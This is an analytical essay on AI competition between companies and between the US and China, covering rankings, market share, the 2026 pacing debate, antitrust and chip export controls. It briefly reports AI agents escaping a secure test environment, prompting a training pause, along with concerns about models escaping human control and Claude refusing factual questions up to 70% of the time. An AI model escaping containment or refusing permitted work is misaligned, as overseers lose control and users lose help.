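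Ding's book is about why some great powers overtake others, and a government that accepted his conclusions might still try to beat its rivals at adopting AI. That would be safer than a race to build the most powerful system, because training engineers and helping hospitals use existing software doesn't require anyone to cut corners on a dangerous new model.

The historical evidence is weaker on military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity and other general-purpose technologies, and in 2023 judged it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, a country still has to manufacture large numbers of drones and other weapons, however good its software is. But AI that can design its own applications and write the software to run them, which electricity could not do, may spread faster than earlier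 technologies, and cyberattacks don't require manufacturing physical weapons.

The economist Paul Krugman criticised a more general form of national rivalry in his 1994 essay "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession". At the time, many Americans feared that Japan was winning an economic contest with the United States. Krugman objected that countries do not compete the way companies do. If Pepsi grows at Coca-Cola's expense, Coca-Cola gets almost nothing in return, because Pepsi's workers buy very little of what Coca-Cola sells. If Japan grows, it becomes a larger market for American exports and a source of better or cheaper imports. Krugman calculated that slower productivity growth at home explained almost all of the slowdown in American living standards since the early 1970s.

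Krugman accepted that countries compete for status and power, and that faster growth in Japan could reduce America's standing, but he argued that a loss of standing is different from a loss of income. By the same reasoning, a Chinese AI model that makes Chinese factories more productive doesn't make American factories less productive, and American companies may benefit if they can use the model too. Some American companies might lose sales, and if AI profits were very large and went mostly to one country, the effect on national income could be larger than in Krugman's examples. His argument is also of little help in assessing military danger, which was not his subject.

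### What national AI rankings measure

There may be several first places in AI, since countries can lead in different things. In *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, written in early 2026, Goldman Sachs executive Cohen distinguishes the races for the best closed model, the best openly available model and the widest use of AI. He thinks the United States leads overall and cites estimates that China makes only 3% as many leading-edge AI chips. But China is adding electricity much faster, and could have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, about four times the total capacity of America's nuclear plants. Cohen expects leads to be "partial and temporary".

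National AI rankings combine such comparisons into a single list. Stanford University's 2024 Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked 36 countries on 42 indicators in areas such as research, investment, education and infrastructure. The 2024 Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, ranked 83 countries on 122 indicators. Both put the United States first and China second. Britain came third in Stanford's ranking and fourth in Tortoise's, behind Singapore.

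A country's rank depends partly on how much weight the compilers give to each indicator. Suppose one country scores 80 for investment and 40 for adoption, while another scores 50 and 75. The first country leads 64 to 60 if investment counts for 60% of the total, but trails 56 to 65 if investment counts for 40%. Stanford's tool lets users choose their own weights, so they can change the order even when nothing about the countries has changed.

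Rankings also can't show whether everyone is gaining or losing. The order would stay the same if every country used AI to halve its rate of medical errors, or if every country's AI systems became more dangerous by the same amount. The compilers have to include separate, absolute measures to show these changes.

A lower rank can still have consequences if people react to it. Investors and researchers may prefer the country at the top, and a government may spend more to recover a lost position. But if a country falls from third to fourth only because another has improved, its own companies and hospitals are no worse than before. Any other loss depends on what the other country improved. More university courses in AI would do it no harm, but a new ability to break into its power grid might harm it greatly.

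Rank is a poor guide to that sort of threat. A rival that moves from a distant second to a close second may become much more dangerous without changing rank. One that takes first place by publishing more research papers may be no more dangerous than before.

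## Market share and rivalry between AI companies

Market share is for companies what a ranking is for countries. The shares of all the firms in a market add up to 100%, so one firm can gain share only if another loses it. But the firms' combined profits, the size of the market and the damage from accidents can all rise or fall, so a firm that makes market share its goal is pursuing a constant-sum goal in a general-sum game.

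### Gaining share and losing money

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each have 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month and cost $10 a month to serve. The table uses invented numbers to show three things that might happen next. In the last row, prices are back at $20 and an accident at B has frightened customers away from both companies.

| Situation | A's subscribers | A's share | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
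|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | 10 million | 50% | $100 million | $100 million |
| A cuts its price to $15 | 14 million | 64% | $70 million | $80 million |
| B matches the cut | 11.5 million | 50% | $57.5 million | $57.5 million |
| B has an accident | 7 million | 58% | $70 million | $50 million |

A's price cut raises its share and lowers both firms' profits. It could still be a good investment. If A later went back to $20 and kept all 14 million subscribers, it would earn $140 million a month, and three weeks or so of that would pay for each month of the cut. If B matches the cut, A gains no share at all. (Customers benefit from the price war, so what is bad for both firms need not be bad for everyone.)

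After company B's accident, company A has a larger share of a smaller market and earns less than before. A manager at A whose bonus depended on market share would still be rewarded.

### Managers who try to beat their rivals

In *Competitor Orientation* (1996), J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy asked participants to choose between pricing plans and showed them how much each plan would earn for their own company. When participants also saw the competitor's profits, more than 40% gave up some of their own company's profit to beat or harm the competitor.

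Armstrong and Collopy also studied 20 large American companies whose pricing goals the economist Robert Lanzillotti had recorded in interviews in the 1950s. Over the following decades, the companies that had aimed at market share tended to earn lower returns than those that had aimed at profit. In *Competitor-oriented Objectives: The Myth of Market Share* (2007), Armstrong and Kesten Green added 12 newer studies, one of them their own, and concluded that competitor-oriented goals are harmful, especially when managers receive information about competitors' shares.

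The pricing problem was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by choosing to beat the competitor. Some may also have assumed that weakening the competitor would raise profits later, which the problem did not rule out. The company data covered only 20 firms, and an industry's decline might cause a firm both to fight for market share and to earn poor returns.

Other research seems to point the opposite way, but the two sets of findings are compatible. In 1975 Robert Buzzell, Bradley Gale and Ralph Sultan reported that businesses with 10 percentage points more market share had a return on investment about 5 points higher. A better product can produce both a high share and a high profit, so this does not mean that a firm will profit from cutting prices to gain share. Neither set of findings comes from an industry in which firms expect an early lead to decide everything, as some people in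 AI do.

### Competitors that create value for each other

In *Co-opetition* (1996), Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff argued that firms cooperate to create value and compete to divide it. They called a firm your complementor if customers value your product more when they also have its product, or if a supplier would rather serve both of you than you alone. The same firm can be both a competitor and a complementor. American Airlines and Delta compete for passengers and landing slots, but when both want a new type of aircraft, Boeing can spread the design cost over more orders.

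AI developers compete with one another, but they also benefit from one another's business. They compete for chips today, but their combined orders give chipmakers a reason to build more factories. They compete for customers, yet a business that has learned to use one company's model will find it easier to use another's. They also depend on one another's reputation for safety.

A firm that causes an accident pays for compensation and repairs and loses customers to rivals, but the whole industry faces new regulation and a general loss of trust. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulators tightened the rules for every American reactor. The companies that ran the reactors set up a joint institute the same year to inspect one another's plants. Cooperating was easier for them than it would be for AI developers, because most electricity companies served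 separate regions and did not compete for customers.

Government restrictions on one AI company can also spread to another, even when no accident has happened. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

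When firms share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to care about its rivals' precautions but less reason to pay for its own. If an accident would cost the industry $10 billion and the firm responsible would bear only $3 billion of that, a $4 billion precaution certain to prevent it is worthwhile for the industry but not for the firm. Joint standards or liability can close this gap.

### Which early advantages last

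The stronger the lasting advantage of being early, the more sense it makes to fight for market share. In a 1993 study of 50 product categories, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that became early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and did much better in the long run. Pioneers had looked more successful in earlier studies, partly because those studies surveyed only surviving firms.

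The AI market has changed faster than most of those markets. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. An investor's estimate deserves some caution, but it suggests that having the best-known model did not lock in business customers. Long contracts for chips and electricity, consumers' habits, and the records that an assistant keeps about them are probably harder for a rival to copy. If AI speeds up research, it could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, and a company that expects this will find little reassurance in the history of ordinary products.

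### Testing one another's models

Competing AI companies cooperate on some safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse than it would like. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70% of the time, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over a breach of its commercial terms, but said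 it would keep access open for safety evaluations. The two companies could evidently cooperate on safety testing, which benefited both, while remaining commercial rivals.

Chinese developers have also begun to publish more about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for the most serious risks, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Companies can adopt such practices without a treaty, although a few recent reports do not establish a new norm.

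In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models across the industry. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders had endorsed the idea, but that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

### The call to pace the frontier

Discussion of a coordinated slowdown had been growing for months. In June 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Quartz reported that Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

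On 28 July, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison recorded 1,324 signatures at publication, and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

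Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Not everyone who signed wanted the same thing. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

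In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the advance of AI capabilities. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis did so the same day.

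Amodei proposed that leading developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He also proposed that the government help American companies coordinate, and that democracies work together and seek agreements with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting the evaluators. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be because of the costs of monitoring and proving that a system is safe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

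Agreeing in public required little of the four men, so their companies' later actions are better evidence. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Hassabis and Musk agreed with Amodei, but it mentions no specific commitment by Google or Musk's company, SpaceXAI. OpenAI paused training in late September, for the second time, after its agents escaped from a secure test environment.

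Anthropic's record is mixed. In early November, ABC News reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence about its own research, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. It then delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

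The acceleration shows that Amodei's call had not yet slowed his own company. It does not prove that he was insincere, because a company can want a joint slowdown and still speed up while its rivals are racing. The delay is stronger evidence of restraint because Anthropic gave something up without waiting for an agreement. It is unclear how much, since a developer can keep improving and releasing models it has already trained.

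If one developer waited for safety reasons and its rival did the same, that would count against Tan's pessimistic model of deployment. These two stops are the closest example so far, but OpenAI stopped because of an incident in its own systems, two months before news of Anthropic's delay, and neither company appears to have been responding to the other.

At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, which proposed principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from fully automating its own improvement. Unlike a voluntary pact, a law would bind companies that had never agreed to slow down.

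### Safety agreement or cartel?

Companies that agree to hold back a product may be protecting the public or their profits. In the first case they gain by avoiding a disaster, and in the second by spending less to keep their customers. Either way, each company prefers joint restraint to a race, so observers cannot tell from the companies' enthusiasm which kind of agreement it is.

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on the day of Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies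 controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The companies might reply that four industry leaders who agree in public have not made a contract, and that competitors may lawfully make similar decisions independently. Arguing that the slowdown is good for safety would be riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the law does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful, a judgment only Congress could make.

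Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. A 2015 law had set a precedent by letting companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Both could be right, since a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone, but an agreement on how fast everyone may train is much harder to defend.

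Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and permission to agree on limits. By October the companies were seeking a broad exemption, a bid the administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, but they too proposed a way to hold safety talks.

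The worry that oversight or a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition is reasonable. Audits and evaluators cost a company worth $1.3 trillion proportionally far less than they cost a new one, and a freeze that applied to everybody would preserve the leaders' advantage. Zuckerberg's opposition is what one would expect if a slowdown favoured the leading companies, though a company may also oppose a slowdown because it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

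A limit that applies only at the frontier would work differently from a cartel of incumbents, which would want to keep its members' lead. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the leader slows down while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead. An agreement of this kind would leave smaller developers free to advance up to the safety threshold and would not cover prices. Somebody other than the leading companies would need to set the threshold, because those companies could otherwise place it just above their own models and just below their rivals' next ones.

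## How officials and experts in the US and China describe the competition

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. The next day, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether it should. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI wins". According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for bringing up dangers that "won't happen".

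Trump had used similar words in July. Early that month, he told CNBC that whoever was number one would "really win the race", and that AI needed some guardrails but "as little as possible" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). Three weeks later, he said that whoever won the race was "probably going to win, period" (IANS, *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI*, 2026).

A slogan like this leaves open what the winner gets and what happens to everybody else. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that Trump also thought winning would help address the risks. Models of AI races give this view some support, because in them a country with a secure lead can often take more precautions than one in a close contest. But the view holds only if the leader uses its lead to take those precautions, since a lead over China does not by itself keep an American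 system under control.

### How the race became official policy

Writers were describing AI as a contest well before the present rivalry. In 2020 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a count based on more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, drawn from Reuters and the American publications Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The count covered any description of AI development as a race between governments or companies, from "arms race" to "battle for talent".

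The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the language to explain the state of the world, though a growing share used it to argue for policy changes or criticised the language itself. In the United States, the people who used it to argue for policy changes came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Elsewhere they came most often from the French and Russian governments.

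The peak in CSET's count came two years before China's State Council published its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says this plan set off American fears of losing to China. CSET's count can't show whether talk of a race with China then became more common, because it combines every kind of competition. It also ends three years before ChatGPT's release.

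Criticism of the race framing also began early. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races instead of one between two powers, because AI is software with many uses, more like electricity than a battleship.

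By the time Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in 2024, some people in Washington saw the competition as a race to build AGI. They expected AGI soon, thought it might arrive suddenly, and believed that the country that built it first would dominate the others. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion dollars of computing and energy infrastructure. Transformer reports that similar ideas had already spread among officials in the Biden administration.

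The Trump administration still called the competition a "race" but defined winning differently. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the statement that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The government's *AI Action Plan* website explains that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with experts' comments, compares winning the AI race to winning the space race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

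These races have different payoffs. A race for market share among the world's AI users is constant-sum, while a race to AGI that risks a loss of control is general-sum. An official who wants to win the first could support an agreement to avoid the second, but calling both a "race" makes that hard to see. The Action Plan's aims include research on controlling AI systems, testing for national security risks, and biosecurity, none of which requires China to lose.

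### Companies with a reason to talk about China

Transformer argues that AI companies promoted the race with China because it served their interests, with examples from almost every year since 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race while arguing against separate state laws. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules.

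Some companies wanted government contracts more than looser rules. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

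This is good evidence that companies used the argument when it helped them, but weaker evidence that they created the belief in a race or that the belief is false. China's 2017 plan was real, and CSET found that senators and defence officials, as well as people from the technology sector, used competition language to argue for change. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

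Advocates' beliefs in this debate mostly match their financial interests, so it is hard to test their sincerity by looking for support for policies that cost them money. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay and invested in chips, energy and data centres. Someone who believed the essay would make those investments, and would also profit if others came to believe it. Amodei wants strict controls on chip sales to China, and Anthropic restricts access to its models there, which must lose it some customers. But the chip controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

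Nvidia, which sells the chips, started from the same premise but called the controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. People can use the same phrase to argue for an export ban or for lifting it, so its popularity is weak evidence of which policy would work. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that in Washington you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

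Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, which it says shaped the Biden administration's approach to China. The article criticizes that approach, so the shared funder does not obviously explain its conclusions.

The language may also have had effects in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that the opening line of the Action Plan had made life difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Proposing restraint at home looks naive when a rival has announced that it is racing for dominance. The participant's comment is a single remark, but it fits the point that a government's words, unlike the name of a laboratory game, can reveal its plans.

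### Chip export controls and relative gains

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 9 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee on the sales. Critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "selling out" national security. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres.

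*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of buyers passing chips on. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced "SI" models with American chips. SI stands for "super intelligence", but the term does not necessarily refer to superhuman systems here. The White House had said in September that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

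A ban on sales costs American companies money and deprives China of computing power. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much American officials care about China's loss, and why. The table uses invented figures, in billions of dollars, and k is again the weight a government gives to its rival's gains and losses.

| Assumption | Cost to the US | Harm to the US prevented | Cost to China | The ban is worthwhile if |
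|---|---|---|---|---|
| China would use the chips only for business | 10 | 0 | 30 | k is above 0.33 |
| China soon makes its own chips | 10 | 0 | 8 | Never |
| China would also use the chips to attack American networks | 10 | 15 | 30 | Always |

In the first row, the United States would impose the ban only if it valued China's loss for its own sake. In the last, even a government that did not care about rank would impose it, because the ban prevents more harm than it causes. Most supporters of the controls reason as in the last row. Amodei has warned that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, a claim partly about rank and partly about danger.

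Some opponents of the controls are just as competitive as the supporters. Sacks made the argument in the second row, that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. He and Amodei disagree about how China would respond to the controls, and someone who saw the whole rivalry as zero-sum could agree with either.

Babic and Wong (2026), philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, come closer to arguing from absolute gains in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They object that the case for controls leaves out cheaper electronics for American households and the leverage that the United States gains when others depend on its technology. Cheaper electronics are an absolute gain, but leverage is an advantage over other countries, so that point belongs with Sacks's argument.

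Babic and Wong conclude that AI competition is a stag hunt, but their reasoning is doubtful. They argue that one person's use of an AI model doesn't stop another person from using it, while its owner can still shut people out. Economists usually call this a club good, and a television subscription is another example. But whether AI is a club good doesn't tell us whether two rivals prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. The argument also fits models better than chips, because a chip in a data centre in Shenzhen can't also be in one in Texas.

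The evidence on whether the controls work is mixed. Babic and Wong quote the historian Chris Miller's judgment that the controls significantly slowed China's chipmaking. But Chinese AI models have improved greatly in the meantime. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), points out that Kimi K3, released by a Beijing company in July 2026, came fourth in an independent comparison of 189 models. The controls did not stop China from staying close to the US, but that does not show they failed, because China might have done better still with more American chips.

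Supporters also hope that a larger lead would give American developers time for safety work. It is less certain whether this would calm the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead can make both states pause even if they don't trust each other, but if the laggard fears a disaster less, it will race even when it is sure the leader will pause.

Many American legislators want tighter controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a bill passed by the House to cover rented computing power, and Senate proposals to track chips and make allies match the American restrictions. The same article reports a dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments over whether Commerce had acted too slowly against a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up"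 in relations with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." Good relations with a rival would have no value in a zero-sum contest, so Trump's policy is evidently less zero-sum than his slogan.

### Chinese officials and scholars

Chinese officials usually object to calling the competition a race, at least when addressing foreigners. Amodei's September essay called both for cooperation and for continuing to slow China's progress. After it was published, the Foreign Ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

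On 16 November 2026, the same day as the new American chip rule, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that such risks cross borders quickly and that no country can manage them alone.

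In the essay, Qing Yuan describes a shared catastrophic cost but also discusses who holds the advantage, complaining that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also accuses unnamed countries of splitting the world's AI supply chain with unilateral export controls, and argues that other governments should oppose any country that puts its own security above everyone else's.

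Qing Yuan's essay proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This may be realistic, but it postpones dealing with the danger that the essay treats as the most alarming. Qing Yuan also wants innovation and risk control to advance together, and proposes to achieve this by speeding up the development of tools for detecting and managing risks. In the American debate, the same goal might mean slowing innovation down.

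It is unclear how much the essay reveals about policy. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same dangers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published two months earlier.

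Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues more fully against the race description in an undated essay, *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao says the description hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software. Xiao argues that it also makes speed the priority and leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao's most original point is that if an AI system malfunctions and disrupts another country's networks, that country's government may mistake the failure for an attack and may have very little time to find out the cause.

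Xiao proposes managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities, without asking either country to stop competing. That could work for accidents, where a hotline or a joint exercise weakens neither side's position. Separating the two is harder when the danger comes from the speed of the competition, because a government then can't reduce the risk without giving up some capability.

Chinese writers also use competitive language, particularly for domestic readers. Zhou describes an escalating "model race" and says major countries regard AI as a key field for seizing the commanding heights of future development. Zhou also says the success of cheap, openly available Chinese models challenges American companies' business model.

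### General AI or wide adoption?

Much of the American argument for racing assumes that China is also racing towards AGI. In spring 2026 Transformer argued that the Chinese government was not. The government's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

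The Chinese government could pursue AGI without announcing it, so its actions are stronger evidence of its aims than what it publishes. Transformer reports that the government had made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably need. Chinese companies also had far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

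But China's low spending is not clear evidence of its aims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Transformer that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and adoption partly because of constraints on the industry. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy enough chips might do the same. If so, looser export controls on chips could change the government's aims or reveal the ones it already has.

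The companies' ambitions also differ from the government's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026, Chinese developers were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the general approach "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but haven't yet taken in that it might far surpass them.

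This evidence suggests that, up to spring 2026, the Chinese government's public priority was adoption, while some Chinese companies pursued AGI and were getting closer to the frontier. The later statements from the companies and from Qiushi suggest that AGI was becoming more important to both the government and the companies. One essay and a few interviews do not show that there is a national AGI programme, though nobody outside the government can rule out a secret one.

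A country can want AI to be widely adopted and still compete with its rivals. China's AI+ Initiative is mainly about using AI at home, and improving a Chinese hospital does not harm an American one. But China is also trying to spread its models abroad, while the American plan aims to get other countries to adopt American systems, so the two governments are competing for foreign market share.

If American officials are wrong about China's aims, the rivalry may partly resemble Plous's perceptual dilemma, in which each side arms because it misreads the other. A Chinese government mainly interested in adopting AI would give up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence. But if it doesn't expect superintelligence soon, it has little reason to accept intrusive inspections to prevent it. The Qiushi essay matters even if it changed no policy, because a government that fears losing control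 of AI has its own motive for restraint.

### Competing and negotiating at the same time

Many of the people who describe AI as a competition also want the two countries to hold talks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, is perhaps the clearest example. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (January 2026), Sullivan recalls working hard in government to keep the American lead, and expects the race for military and commercial leadership to intensify. He argues that this makes diplomacy more necessary, because both countries face terrorists armed with AI, military systems that might start a war by accident and, further ahead, AI with aims its makers did not intend.

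Sullivan's main evidence that the two approaches can go together is the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which took more than a year to negotiate. It is a real precedent, but an easy one in that neither country had to slow its AI development to agree to it. The same is true of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, even as the two countries compete for supremacy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

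Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after that meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that a day earlier he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump's two positions are consistent if the guardrails are narrow enough not to interfere with the race.

Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, and he also wants China to join in pacing AI development. One defence of this position is that a country with a secure lead can safely offer restraint. But the Chinese government would have to accept a request to slow down from people who are already trying to slow it down. Its hostile response may be partly reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount an offer because it comes from an adversary, but its suspicion also had a basis, because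 Amodei's essay openly called for holding China back.

### What quotations cannot show

Statements like these show that some powerful people hold a view, but not that the view is common. Reporters quote presidents and chief executives far more often than the officials who draft policy, and Chinese officials seldom disagree with the Party in public. Public speakers also choose their words for their audience. Bessent wrote in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. By November he was describing an agreement with China on human control. He may have changed his mind or been addressing different people.

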